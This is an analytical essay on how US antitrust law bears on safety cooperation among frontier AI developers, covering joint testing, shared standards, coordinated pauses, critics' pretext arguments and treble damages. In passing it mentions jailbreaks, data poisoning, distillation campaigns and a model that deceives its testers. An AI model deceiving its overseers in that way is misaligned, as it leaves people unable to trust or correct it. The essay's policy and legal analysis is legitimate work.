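Developers' statements about antitrust since September 18 are harder to interpret. Stan reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint almost entirely from executives' public statements. The four defendants now have good reason to let lawyers check everything they say on the subject, so an executive who stops talking about coordination may be following legal advice rather than changing their mind.

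Amodei put more weight on government when he returned to the subject in November. The second step of his September plan was for companies to coordinate with one another. In Part 2, he summarizes that step as democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI. He proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the most advanced AI. He says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and has taken first steps toward following the other principles voluntarily.

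The change of emphasis could be a response to the lawsuit, to the government's cool reception of the waiver, or to the fact that a law would work better. It is better evidence that Amodei wants to slow down than his request for a waiver was, because a waiver would have left every developer, including Anthropic, free to continue at full speed. A legal speed limit would bind Anthropic even if the company later changed its mind, although it would bind its competitors too.

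## Which kinds of safety cooperation carry legal risk

A judge would treat a warning about a faulty model very differently from a promise to halt training, though both are safety cooperation. Courts have hardly dealt with agreements between AI developers, so lawyers reason from cases about engineers, dentists and makers of electrical conduit. The most important factors in those cases are how much an agreement takes away from customers and how firmly the rivals bind themselves to each other. Ranking the kinds of cooperation by these factors shows only their relative risk. Someone who believes, as Miller does, that antitrust law leaves developers more room than the waiver debate suggests could rate every kind as less risky without changing the order.

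### Publishing, warnings and joint tests

Publishing safety research carries almost no risk. A developer makes no agreement with competitors by posting a paper on how to catch a model lying, and customers can read the paper as easily as competitors can. A plaintiff would have to argue that the paper signaled something to rivals, for example by revealing when the developer planned to release its next model. The developer can avoid that risk by leaving its business plans out.

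Private warnings carry slightly more legal risk because outsiders can't see what else the companies discussed. Suppose one developer finds a jailbreak, an input that gets around a model's safeguards, that works on several companies' models, and it warns the others. Customers get safer products, and nobody produces less or charges more. In a 2014 policy statement, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They left the statement in force when they withdrew their general guidelines in 2024. But the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, points out that the statement focuses on technical details such as IP addresses. It does not clearly cover jailbreaks or data poisoning, which corrupts the material a model learns from.

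Sharing becomes riskier when a group keeps its knowledge from competitors. In April 2026, Anthropic gave more than 40 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Apple, exclusive access to a model called Claude Mythos so that they could find and fix security flaws. Madhavi Singh warned that this consortium, Project Glasswing, could violate Section 1 in two ways. Members exchange technical data and best practices in private, which could lead them to behave alike in the market. They could also be jointly refusing to deal with outsiders, and courts condemn some such boycotts per se. The members include the security company CrowdStrike but not smaller security firms. Anthropic's best reply is that a company may normally choose its own customers. The boycott argument would need evidence that the members had agreed among themselves to keep others out.

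Joint testing also carries fairly low legal risk when the models are already public, because the testers learn little that a paying customer could not. Testing an unreleased model is riskier because it shows a competitor what the company will soon sell. A plaintiff could argue that each developer used the tests to plan its own releases around the other's. The developers could answer that they kept their testers apart from their sales staff and passed on only the safety results. However, Felstead notes that access to an unreleased model may by itself let a competitor infer sensitive information, so this precaution would reduce the risk but not remove it.

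The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 partly protects joint research by requiring courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures, including ventures that test products. Felstead thinks the act would probably cover developers that design safety tests together. But it guarantees the rule of reason only to companies making or performing a contract, and Just Security reports that formal contracts often don't suit fast-moving AI research. Even without the act, courts would probably apply the rule of reason to joint testing, as they do to most agreements between competitors.

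### Common standards

An agreement on a product standard is also an agreement not to make certain products. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* (Cullen O'Keefe, 2021) quotes the Supreme Court on this point from *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). In that case, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote against allowing plastic conduit. The Court observed that private safety standards can help competition if they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure for setting them stops members with a commercial interest from biasing them. For that reason, most lower courts had applied the rule of reason to standards.

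The risk depends on what the standard requires. Developers who agree on how to measure a model's skill at biology remain free to release whatever they like, but if they agree not to release any model above a certain score, they have limited their output. A small developer could complain that the leaders had chosen tests that only they could afford. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce collection thinks a standards organization could deal with safety under existing law, while another warns that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". The 1993 act now also covers standards organizations, but not the companies that take part in them.

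Government involvement does not by itself protect companies from antitrust liability. The signatories of a September 2026 White House accord on AI will "meet regularly to establish standards", which may raise antitrust concerns, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their plan to prop up gasoline prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity because Congress had not authorized the plan. The AI accord is easier to defend because its commitments concern safety controls rather than prices or the speed of development.

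### Data on attackers and customers

A developer that catches criminals who are using its model can describe their methods to other developers at fairly low legal risk. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts private companies from antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators for security purposes. Companies can rely on the act only as long as Congress keeps renewing it. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the act already covers relevant AI research, but he recommends an explicit exemption because this is uncertain.

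The risk rises when the data identify ordinary customers. A competitor can learn from a customer list whom to approach and what they buy, and companies could use the list to divide the market between them. The risk also rises if developers decide together whom to block, because the owner of a blocked account can call this a boycott.

Distillation raises both problems, because the blocked account may belong to a competitor with a cheaper model. The developers would reply that they were stopping fraud. An April 2026 White House memo, quoted by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, describes campaigns that use tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection. The developers' defense would be stronger if they had shared only information that identifies an attack and had each decided alone which accounts to close.

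### Agreed release delays

When two developers agree to delay releasing their models for a month so that software makers can repair their products, a plaintiff sees competitors fixing the date when customers can buy the models.

The developers could defend the delay as a minor part of a larger project that benefits buyers. Under the 2000 guidelines, the agencies applied the rule of reason to a restriction if it was reasonably necessary to a joint project that made the companies more efficient. Courts use a similar idea, called the ancillary restraints doctrine. The developers would say that they were working together to repair software their customers depend on, and that the delay was short and ended on a fixed date.

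The developers would have difficulty showing that the agreement was necessary, because each could have held back its own model and worked with the software makers separately. If they reply that neither would have waited without the other's promise, they admit that the agreement kept a product from customers. The bill introduced in July 2026 would protect some joint delays, which suggests that its drafters did not think current law protected them clearly enough.

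### A coordinated pause in four versions

Alaga and Schuett's 2023 scheme helps show how the details of a pause affect the legal risk. Suppose Developer A's new model fails a test of whether it would help someone make a biological weapon, and Developer B plans to release a similar model in a month. The scheme calls for B to pause too and to hold back related research. Felstead analyzed the scheme's four versions in 2025.

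In a voluntary pause, one developer, A, stops work and says so publicly. Another, B, has promised nothing, so A has no assurance that B will stop too, though the public may press it to. If B then decides on its own to stop, there is no agreement between them.

Under a pausing agreement, developers A and B commit by contract to have a third party test their models, to notify each other of failures, and to pause if either model fails. If A's model fails, B must stop work because of a promise to its competitor, even if nobody has found a danger in B's own model. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would treat this as an output restriction and condemn it per se. A plaintiff would then have to prove little more than that the contract exists.

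**A shared auditor.** A and B have no contract with each other, but each has signed one with the same outside auditor and agreed to pause if the auditor reports that the other's model has failed. Felstead considers this more defensible because an independent auditor applying objective tests gives the developers an argument for the rule of reason. He also raises the possibility that the auditor could count as a standards organization. But one company's failed test would still stop the other company's product, and the separate contracts may not protect them. Courts can find a single "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy when competitors each deal with the same middleman and each relies on the others to do the same.

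**A legal requirement.** If Congress ordered developers to pause after a failed test, they would not violate antitrust law by obeying. They could also lobby together for such a law, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust suits since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), even when the lobbyists want to hurt their competitors.

The main legal uncertainty is whether a court would apply the per se rule or the rule of reason to the second and third versions. Felstead notes that courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to types of arrangements they have little experience with, and no judge has much experience with pauses that start after a failed safety test. A plaintiff would respond by citing *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), in which the Supreme Court refused to reconsider the per se rule for each new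 industry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* supports the developers on economic grounds. It models a race between three developers and concludes that the law should distinguish the pacing of research from agreements on prices or output, though it does not claim to show that an exemption would be harmless. This distinction is easier to draw when research is years from a product than when a model is due next month.

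### Why safety is a weak defense

Even under the rule of reason, the developers would have to overcome the precedent of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The engineers in that case argued, unsuccessfully, that low bids would tempt them to do inferior work. O'Keefe points out that this closely resembles the argument against an AI race, which is that competition leads developers to spend too little on safety.

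The Supreme Court was willing to assume that competition sometimes has bad results, but held that the Sherman Act "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad", so it did not need to decide whether the engineers were right about the danger. An exception for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". Cars, medicines and ladders can all kill people, so many industries could claim such an exception. The Court applied the same reasoning in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), when it rejected protecting the quality of care as a justification for dentists' agreement to withhold X-rays from insurers.

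Felstead considers the possible answer that a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause that begins only after a failed test, because the worst dangers of AI are catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who have bought nothing from the developers. One can add that a client who fears shoddy engineering can pay for a more careful engineer, whereas the victims of an engineered pandemic have no such choice. The engineers' rule also banned competitive bidding on every project, however simple, and the Court objected to that breadth. A pause limited to models with a dangerous ability would be much narrower.

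This answer has serious weaknesses. A collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, so the Court had already dealt with a case involving harm to outsiders. O'Keefe adds that courts count only benefits to consumers in the market, so reducing the risk to everyone else does not qualify. Protecting those other people is the strongest moral reason for a pause, but it is among the weakest legal arguments for one. One of the Chamber's experts defends this rule on the practical ground that if courts accepted safety as a justification for less competition, they would be asked to accept many other social goals.

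### A narrower route through professional ethics

O'Keefe looks for a way to avoid the per se rule without asking judges to weigh competition against catastrophe. The Supreme Court has sometimes treated rules that professionals make for themselves more leniently than agreements between ordinary businesses. He derives three conditions for this leniency from the cases. A professional body must issue the rule, the rule must not directly affect prices or output, and it must aim to correct a market failure, such as clients knowing much less than the professionals they hire.

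His main authority is *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), about a dentists' code that restricted advertisements promising low prices. The Court required a full rule-of-reason inquiry because patients have trouble judging dental services and the code might protect them from misleading claims. By analogy, an association of AI engineers could forbid its members to build unsafe AI. Engineers know far more than their clients about whether a system is safe, so the rule would address a similar problem. Medical and engineering associations already have ethics rules about unscientific treatments and unsafe designs.

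O'Keefe claims only that the argument for the rule of reason is plausible, not that the engineers would win. In one of his own examples, *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983), an appeals court declined to apply the per se rule to an ethics code that kept doctors from associating with chiropractors. The chiropractors still won after a second trial, and the appeals court upheld their victory in 1990.

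The route also covers less than many supporters of a pause want. A ban on building defective systems resembles an ordinary ethics rule, but a six-month halt to all large training runs would directly reduce output by stopping safe models along with unsafe ones. O'Keefe suggests that engineers arguably have no financial interest in the ban, which would count in their favor, but this is harder to argue for engineers who own shares in their employers. A court might also doubt the association's independence if the leading developers had organized it.

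### Agreements, parallel action and public promises

A developer that wants to avoid these problems can act alone, but it must still be careful about what it tells its rivals. It may lawfully match their behavior if it acts "without any communication with them on the subject", according to a summary of the rule quoted in Mondaq's *Ten Design Guidelines to Mitigate the Risk of AI Pricing Tool Noncompliance*. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007) that a complaint cannot rest on parallel behavior alone and must include facts that point to an agreement.

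A public promise to pause if rivals do is hard to classify under this rule, because it is a communication on that subject. Much depends on what would trigger the pause. "We will stop if our model fails this test" describes one company's policy, so it gives rivals nothing to accept. "We will stop if our competitors stop" is closer to an offer, which competitors could accept by stopping. Anthropic's 2026 statement that it expected to slow down or pause if others verifiably did the same is the second type, although an expectation is weaker than a promise.

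If nobody responds to such a promise, there is no agreement and so no violation of Section 1. The FTC can still act under its own statute, which it has used against invitations to collude that nobody accepted. In 2006 it settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. On a public call with analysts, the company's chief executive had said it would stop fighting for its only rival's customers, but would resume the price war if the rival did not reciprocate. A conditional promise to pause has the same structure, though its purpose is much more sympathetic and the FTC might choose not to pursue it.

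The risk is greater if competitors do pause. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a theater chain sent eight film distributors a letter proposing new restrictions on other theaters, and each distributor could see that the others had received it. The distributors went along, and the Supreme Court held that they had conspired, even without proof that they had spoken to one another. Courts also ask whether a company's action would have been against its own interest if it hadn't expected others to do the same. A plaintiff could quote the Anthropic Institute's doubts about pausing alone to argue that no developer would have paused without an understanding with its competitors.

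The best defense would be that each company had an independent reason for its decision. If a published test shows that a new type of model can help make a biological weapon, several developers might stop work on such models without relying on one another. That is easier to defend than several developers stopping after one of them has offered to stop. Even the consumers who sued in September 2026 do not object to each company slowing down on its own, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026). But a company that relies on this defense cannot also ask its competitors to let it verify their pauses.

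### The ranking

| Kind of cooperation | Likely legal test | Risk | Where experts disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety research | None, without an agreement | Very low | Little disagreement |
| Sharing vulnerabilities | Rule of reason | Low; higher for a closed group | Whether a group like Project Glasswing is a boycott |
| Joint testing | Rule of reason | Low for public models, moderate for unreleased ones | How much the 1993 act helps informal research |
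| Common standards | Usually rule of reason | Low for measurement, higher for limits on release | Whether existing law is enough to stop leaders from excluding rivals |
| Sharing data on attackers or customers | Exemption for some threat data; otherwise usually rule of reason | Low for technical data, high for joint blocking | Whether existing protections cover AI-specific threats |
| Agreed release delay | Unsettled | High | Whether the delay is necessary to a project that helps buyers |
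| Coordinated pause by agreement | Per se rule or rule of reason | Very high | Which test applies, and whether harm to outsiders can count |

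## The argument that the risk is overstated or a pretext

Critics of the proposed waiver make two claims, which they often conflate. The legal claim is that AI developers can already do most useful safety work jointly without breaking the law. The motive claim is that developers cite antitrust law to win an exemption, escape blame for moving too fast, or shape the rules in their own favor. Either claim could be true without the other, because honest lawyers may overestimate a small risk and an executive with selfish motives may accurately describe a large one.

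The claim that the antitrust risk is overstated can conflict with the claim that it is a pretext. A company doesn't need an exemption to do something lawful, so a critic who calls the waiver a license for a cartel assumes that the law now forbids what the companies want to do. Both claims can hold only if they concern different conduct. For example, developers may already be free to share test results, and may want the exemption in order to limit how fast they release models. This is the most coherent version of the critics' case, but it leaves out an honest reason for wanting a statute, which is that a company may want Congress to confirm that a project is lawful so that it never has to prove this in court.

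### The claim that existing law is enough

Some experts, including former FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya, think the Justice Department and the FTC settled the matter with their 2014 statement on cyber threats. Yildirim reports that they believe the same position can cover the safety coordination AI developers propose, and that Congress therefore has no reason to amend the law.

The agencies had approved of sharing threat data because it is usually technical and very different from prices, output or business plans. *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that the same is true of AI. It concludes that companies can cooperate on safety without affecting prices, output or the intensity of competition.

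The comparison works well for warnings. If one developer warns another that a certain kind of prompt makes models give instructions for a nerve agent, the other learns nothing about the first developer's prices. The comparison is looser for problems that involve no attacker. The Competitive Enterprise Institute distinguishes AI security, which concerns whether someone can compromise a system, from AI safety, which concerns whether the system will behave as intended. A model that deceives its testers without outside interference is a safety problem, so a policy about attackers covers it only by analogy. The institute asked the agencies to cover both with a safe harbor, a rule that shields defined conduct from antitrust liability.

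The agencies' 2014 reasoning does not help developers defend a joint delay, because a release date is a business plan and a decision to halt training is a decision about output. If Bedoya meant the comparison to include a slowdown, he stretched the 2014 position too far.

Academic work on AI gives the critics some support. Hua and Belfield looked for tensions between cooperative AI development and EU competition law, and suggested ways to reduce the ones they found. On this view, a company can lower the legal risk by designing a project carefully. But this doesn't fully apply to the United States, because an American court that applies the per se rule won't consider the efficiency defense that EU law allows.

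Of the developers' concerns, critics can best answer the fear of prison. Brookings cites *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), in which the government had prosecuted wallboard makers who called one another to check prices. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove intent in criminal antitrust cases, warning that businesspeople might otherwise give up useful conduct that came close to breaking the law. An engineer who joins a testing project in good faith therefore has very little reason to fear a criminal charge.

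The decision is less reassuring about a pause. Where the per se rule applies, lower courts have generally accepted that knowingly joining the agreement is enough to show criminal intent, whatever the defendants' purpose. A private plaintiff suing for damages does not have to prove criminal intent.

### What the Chamber's experts rejected

In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked its antitrust experts how the law should treat competing AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common answer was to oppose one but ask for guidance from the agencies.

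Opponents of the waiver can fairly cite the panel as evidence that specialists don't want one. The panel is weaker evidence that the law already allows developers to slow down together, because an expert can oppose an exemption while believing that the conduct is illegal and should stay illegal. One respondent wanted regulation instead, because the major developers had shown they lack the right incentives. Another doubted that Congress could write a coherent exemption. A third agreed with the developers that fear of legal risk might stop conduct that is good for competition, but thought this was tolerable and saw little reason to "clutter the law with bespoke exceptions".

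The demand for guidance also counts against the strong form of the legal claim, since companies would need it less if the law were clear. One expert preferred guidance to a statute because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily, but that is a drawback for a developer planning a multi-year project. The venture capital firm a16z (2026) cites the withdrawal of the 2000 guidelines as an example of how legal uncertainty hurts small companies.

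### Being right in court and being free to act

A legal right is less useful to a company that has to defend it for years. In a 2024 analysis that Just Security quotes, the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, predicted that without guidance or a safe harbor, legal teams at the leading companies would be unlikely to allow "any significant cooperation or communication between rank and file employees".

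That prediction was too gloomy in one respect, because OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and worked with Google DeepMind on safety in 2026. But senior people presumably approved those projects, and the prediction was about ordinary employees. A researcher who wants to call a friend at a competitor about a strange test result may still have to ask a lawyer first. Just Security suggests that the time this takes discourages busy researchers.

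Guidance from the federal agencies might make that phone call easier, but it would not bind private plaintiffs or the states. *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* describes comments in which state enforcers rejected bright-line safe harbors for information-sharing and preferred to examine each arrangement as a whole. A developer that relied on a lenient federal policy could be following an approach its home state had already opposed.

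The burden is heaviest for startups. As a16z points out, a small company's only rational choice may be to drop a useful project, but the companies at the center of the waiver debate can afford to defend such a project.

Supporters of legal protection also argue that most of the damage is invisible. The International Center for Law & Economics says it lies in collaborations that companies narrow, delay or abandon because of antitrust risk. This is plausible, but a company could give antitrust risk as its reason whether or not that was true.

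A developer could answer the doubt by describing a project its lawyers had blocked. But it has a decent reason not to, because a company that reveals its lawyers' advice can lose the right to keep related advice secret in court. Meserole's testimony about distillation is the closest thing to a public example.

The two sides disagree less about information-sharing than they appear to. Just Security supports new legislation but concedes that the 2015 statute on cyber threats may not have much changed what antitrust law permitted. It says the statute mattered because it made the law clear. That accepts much of the claim that antitrust law already allows such sharing, and leaves a dispute about how much legal certainty matters.

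### The accusation of a ruse

People who agree on little else suspect the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao made their accusation of a "ruse" in October 2026 in *Washington Monthly*, a magazine that has long campaigned against monopolies. Ferguson, the Trump administration's FTC chair, had already voiced suspicion, which he described as a personal opinion, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026).

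Hanley and Rao also propose a way to structure AI safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington". So they evidently accept that the companies should talk, but object to the exemption.

If the request is a ruse, one possible purpose is to avoid blame, since a company that says the law keeps it from slowing down shifts responsibility to Congress. But then OpenAI should have complained the loudest, because its agents had caused the incident behind Amodei's essay. Instead, OpenAI's Lehane played down the need for a waiver. His response is weak evidence because he had his own reasons for it, but it doesn't look like part of an industry-wide effort to blame antitrust law.

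Another possible purpose is to win an exemption broad enough to cover ordinary collusion. The terms that a company is willing to accept are informative here. Just Security describes the safeguards in the bill introduced in July 2026:

- A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address the dangers listed in the bill.
- It would have to limit the use of anything it learned from competitors for other purposes.
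- It would have to notify the Justice Department before taking part in a joint delay.
- The department could still ask a court to stop conduct that was likely to make the dangers worse.

Companies trying to form a cartel would find these conditions awkward, because one email about protecting profit margins could ruin their defense. Supporting the bill as written would therefore count in a developer's favor, and insisting on something much broader would count against it. The conditions are not foolproof, because they require developers to notify the department but not to get its approval, and officials may find it hard to tell whether a delay is longer than necessary.

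Some critics are suspicious because of earlier warnings. Singh recalls that OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model as possibly too dangerous, and that the large-scale harms did not appear when the company eventually released it. She adds that some critics regard the alarm over Claude Mythos as marketing. But a mistaken warning doesn't prove bad faith, and Anthropic had better evidence for its warning than OpenAI had. Singh reports that Mythos had found thousands of security flaws in one day, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

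### Gomez and the rivals

Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, calls the plan "a cartel by another name" in an essay that Yildirim quotes. He accuses "oligopolies" of using fear "under the pretext of protecting the public" to bend the competition rules, and objects that the dominant companies would get to define safety standards for everyone else.

Gomez has a commercial reason to express distrust of American developers, because his company, Cohere, competes with them. Cohere is Canadian and seeks business from governments and companies in "middle powers", countries that want their own AI without depending on the United States or China. In April 2026, it announced a deal with the German developer Aleph Alpha, one of whose main shareholders committed $600 million in future financing, according to Fortune (2026). Two months later, Fortune quoted Gomez as saying that middle powers should "back champions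 and not spread our bets". Cohere is an obvious candidate to be one of those champions, so warning about American oligopolies also helps Gomez promote his company.

Gomez's doubts about catastrophe are older than the Aleph Alpha deal. In June 2023, he dismissed debates about human extinction as an absurd use of time (Mollman, 2023, *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction 'absurd use of our time…'*). This makes it more likely that he means what he says, but it also exposes a weakness in his argument. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will see little safety benefit in a slowdown and will naturally look for a commercial motive for wanting one. Amodei says he believes the danger is real and close. If he does, then even if Gomez is right about the danger, a slowdown's lack of safety value doesn't show that it is a cartel.

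Gomez's point about who writes the standards applies even if the writers are sincere. Engineers at a leading developer know which tests their own models can pass, and they may sincerely come to see those tests as the important ones. A smaller competitor would have as much difficulty with the tests as if they had been chosen to keep it out.

The developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, have a similar worry. Critics warn that the safety push would sideline American companies that favor more open models (Hallas, 2026, *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*). A company that runs its model on its own servers can monitor users and block misuse, but it loses that control once people can run the model on their own machines. A standard that required monitoring would therefore shut out open-weight models.

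The same fact is also a genuine safety reason for the standard. Just Security notes that users can cheaply remove an open-weight model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Any decision about an exemption should weigh the real harm to competitors, but that harm can't prove why the leading developers want an exemption.

A self-interested claim can still be true, and one way to check it is to see whether people with different interests agree. Felstead believes a court might condemn an agreed pause per se, yet he opposes giving AI developers a general exemption from antitrust law. The Chamber expert who objects to letting safety offset lost competition also sees serious legal obstacles to an agreed slowdown and opposes an exemption. The companies' wider complaint, that antitrust law hampers safety work in general, has much less support from people with different interests. Miller and Bedoya,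 for example, both doubt it.

### Where the critics are right and where they are not

The critics have the better argument about most information-sharing and joint testing, because the legal risk is usually low and several developers have already done both. Antitrust law would be a poor excuse for a developer's failure to warn others about a jailbreak.

Singh distrusts the companies' motives as much as Hanley and Rao do, but she rejects the idea that security work is plainly lawful. She thinks the sharing inside Project Glasswing could violate Section 1, and she recommends a business review letter. She notes that the Justice Department issued several on an expedited timeline during the COVID-19 pandemic, although such a letter does not rule out later enforcement.

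The critics' case is weakest for agreements to delay releases, even modest delays that the government might welcome. Just Security gives an example based on a recent executive order, which asks developers to voluntarily let the government review new frontier models for 30 days before release. Several developers might prefer to give it 90 days, but each might fear losing customers to a competitor that gives only 30. They could solve this problem by all promising 90 days, but competitors would then be agreeing to release their products later.

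Distillation is another example. A developer can make its new model harder to copy by first releasing it only to trusted partners, but if a competitor sells a comparable model to everyone, Chinese developers can copy that one instead. The precaution works only if the leading companies take it together, and Just Security acknowledges that such coordination could resemble an output restriction.

The usual proposals for guidance would not cover these cases. Alden Abbott, the FTC's general counsel from 2018 to 2021, supports new guidance and safe harbors in his comment for the Mercatus Center. But in a passage the Competitive Enterprise Institute quotes, he excludes "naked agreements" on output, meaning restrictions that are not part of a joint project. The developers would have to show that their delay was part of such a project, as they would in court today.

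Critics argue more convincingly that the law should require the 90-day review, so that no developer would need a promise from the others. Brookings suggests a less direct version, with the industry developing rules under official supervision. It cites the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission, and an industry-led body that sets standards, under a federal energy regulator, to prevent blackouts. Both bodies draw their authority from federal statutes, so copying them would also take an act of Congress.

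Congress may take a while to act. In September 2026, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, told reporters that "getting anything done in the near term is going to be challenging". Until Congress acts, a developer that wants everyone to accept a longer review has to persuade its competitors to agree to one, and Section 1 applies to that agreement.

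## What a private antitrust suit can cost

A developer that reaches such an agreement may face more risk from lawsuits by its own customers than from the federal government. Private plaintiffs bring most antitrust suits in the United States, as the FTC acknowledges in a passage that Felstead quotes. The rules for these suits make good sense against secret cartels, but they apply equally to companies that cooperate openly.

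### Treble damages and one-way fees

Section 4 of the Clayton Act of 1914, codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, entitles anyone whose business or property suffers from an antitrust violation to "threefold the damages by him sustained". The trebling is automatic, so a judge cannot reduce the award to the actual loss even if the defendants meant well or the law was unclear when they acted.

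A winning plaintiff also recovers the cost of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee, but a winning defendant can't recover its attorney's fees. If a developer spends $30 million on lawyers to prove that its joint tests were lawful, it bears that expense even if it wins.

Damages are trebled mainly because many violators are never caught. The Antitrust Modernization Commission's *Civil and Criminal Remedies* (2007) gives the example of a company that could gain $100 million from a violation and has a 50% chance of being caught. If it had to repay only the $100 million when caught, it would expect to pay $50 million and keep the rest. With treble damages it would expect to pay $150 million, so the violation would no longer be worthwhile.

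This reasoning hardly applies to a safety agreement that developers announce in a press release. The commission, which Congress had set up to review antitrust law, put the chance of detecting open conduct close to 100%. It still decided against limiting treble damages to secret conduct, partly because an apparently legitimate joint venture can be a disguised cartel. It also declined to let judges choose when to treble damages, because it expected longer trials and inconsistent results. Either change would have greatly helped companies with a good motive and an untested legal argument, such as AI developers planning a pause. Congress has made a few exceptions to treble damages, including one for registered research ventures.

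### How a loss of $6 becomes $900 million

Suppose several developers together have 50 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month, and the developers agree to hold back an improvement for six months. Suppose also that a court finds the agreement unlawful and decides that it made the service worth 5% less than it would otherwise have been. Each subscriber paid $120 over those six months and therefore lost $6.

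Nobody would hire a lawyer to recover $6, or even $18 after trebling, but a class action lets a few subscribers sue on behalf of all of them. The class has lost $300 million, which trebles to an award of $900 million. The award depends heavily on how long the delay lasted and how much value the court thinks subscribers lost.

| Length of delay | Value lost | Loss to the class | Trebled |
|---|---|---|---|
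| 6 months | 1% | $60 million | $180 million |
| 6 months | 5% | $300 million | $900 million |
| 24 months | 20% | $4.8 billion | $14.4 billion |

A sale of employees' shares in October 2025 valued OpenAI at $500 billion. The $900 million award would be less than 0.2% of that, and even the largest award in the table would be about 3%, so such a suit would not threaten the survival of a leading developer. But a company lawyer compares the cost with the company's gain from the project, and a safety project may bring in no revenue.

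The share of value lost would be the hardest number to prove. Buyers who sue a price-fixing cartel can compare the prices they paid during the conspiracy with those before and after it. Subscribers to an AI service would have to show how good a model would have been if developers had released it earlier. The defendants could reply that any figure is guesswork, or that a better-tested model is worth more. This uncertainty makes the plaintiffs' case harder, but it also makes it hard for a developer's lawyers to tell the board what the worst outcome would be.

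### One defendant can owe nearly everything

Antitrust defendants are jointly and severally liable, so the plaintiffs can collect the whole award from any one of them. A defendant that pays more than its share cannot demand contribution (reimbursement) from the others, though it could in most other areas of American law.

In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that an antitrust defendant has no right to contribution, meaning it cannot make its alleged co-conspirators share the damages. A construction company had accused a New Orleans concrete maker of conspiring with unnamed firms to raise prices. During the case, the concrete maker learned which three competitors the construction company suspected, and asked the court to make them share any damages. Congress had written detailed remedies into the antitrust laws without mentioning contribution,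 so the justices left any change to Congress.

Suppose plaintiffs sue four developers, and three settle before trial for $10 million each. If the plaintiffs then prove a loss of $100 million, the court trebles it to $300 million and subtracts the $30 million from the settlements. The fourth developer owes the remaining $270 million plus the plaintiffs' legal fees, and cannot recover any of this from the other three.

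The court subtracts the settlements after trebling the loss. If it subtracted them before trebling, the remaining loss would be $70 million and the fourth developer would owe $210 million. The commission called the existing rules "fundamentally unfair" and proposed subtracting each settling company's fair share of the trebled award whenever that share was larger than its settlement. Under this proposal, if the four developers were of equal size, the fourth would owe $75 million. Congress has not adopted the proposal.

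These rules encourage defendants to settle claims they would probably defeat. If the fourth developer has an 80% chance of winning, its expected loss at trial is 20% of $270 million, or $54 million. Settling for $40 million would save it money on average, even before legal costs. The plaintiffs can also press the remaining defendants harder after each settlement.

A small developer faces the most liability relative to its size. If it had 2 million of the 50 million subscribers in the earlier example, its customers would have lost $12 million, but it could be liable for the full $900 million. A startup's lawyer might therefore reasonably object to an agreement that Google's lawyer would accept.

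Some opponents of contribution told the Supreme Court that companies think harder before joining a conspiracy if they risk having to pay for everyone. The Court also noted that severe penalties could discourage legitimate agreements. Both arguments assume that companies know the rule when they decide whether to cooperate, but the commission found that companies do not appear to think about joint liability until someone sues them. If that is typical, the rule affects settlements more than decisions to cooperate. AI developers, however, have had reason to think about joint liability since the September 2026 lawsuit.

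### State claims, discovery and delay

A single agreement can lead to several suits. State attorneys general who sue for their residents also recover three times the loss, though the U.S. Code requires courts to exclude amounts that duplicate an earlier award for the same injury. Under *Illinois Brick Co. v. Illinois* (1977), usually only direct buyers can recover damages under federal law, but many states let indirect buyers sue under their own antitrust laws. A hospital that buys note-taking software built on a developer's model is an indirect buyer of the model, so it might sue under state law over the same delay that the software company is suing over in federal court.

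In principle, the developer could pay for the same loss twice. Business groups complained to the commission about this, but the law professor Robert Lande testified that such double payment had never happened.

Before any trial, each side must go through discovery, handing over relevant documents and having its employees answer questions under oath. Discovery in a case about an AI slowdown would cover years of messages about release dates, test results and competitors. Court orders can keep trade secrets confidential, but executives and researchers would lose working time, and embarrassing emails could come out at trial.

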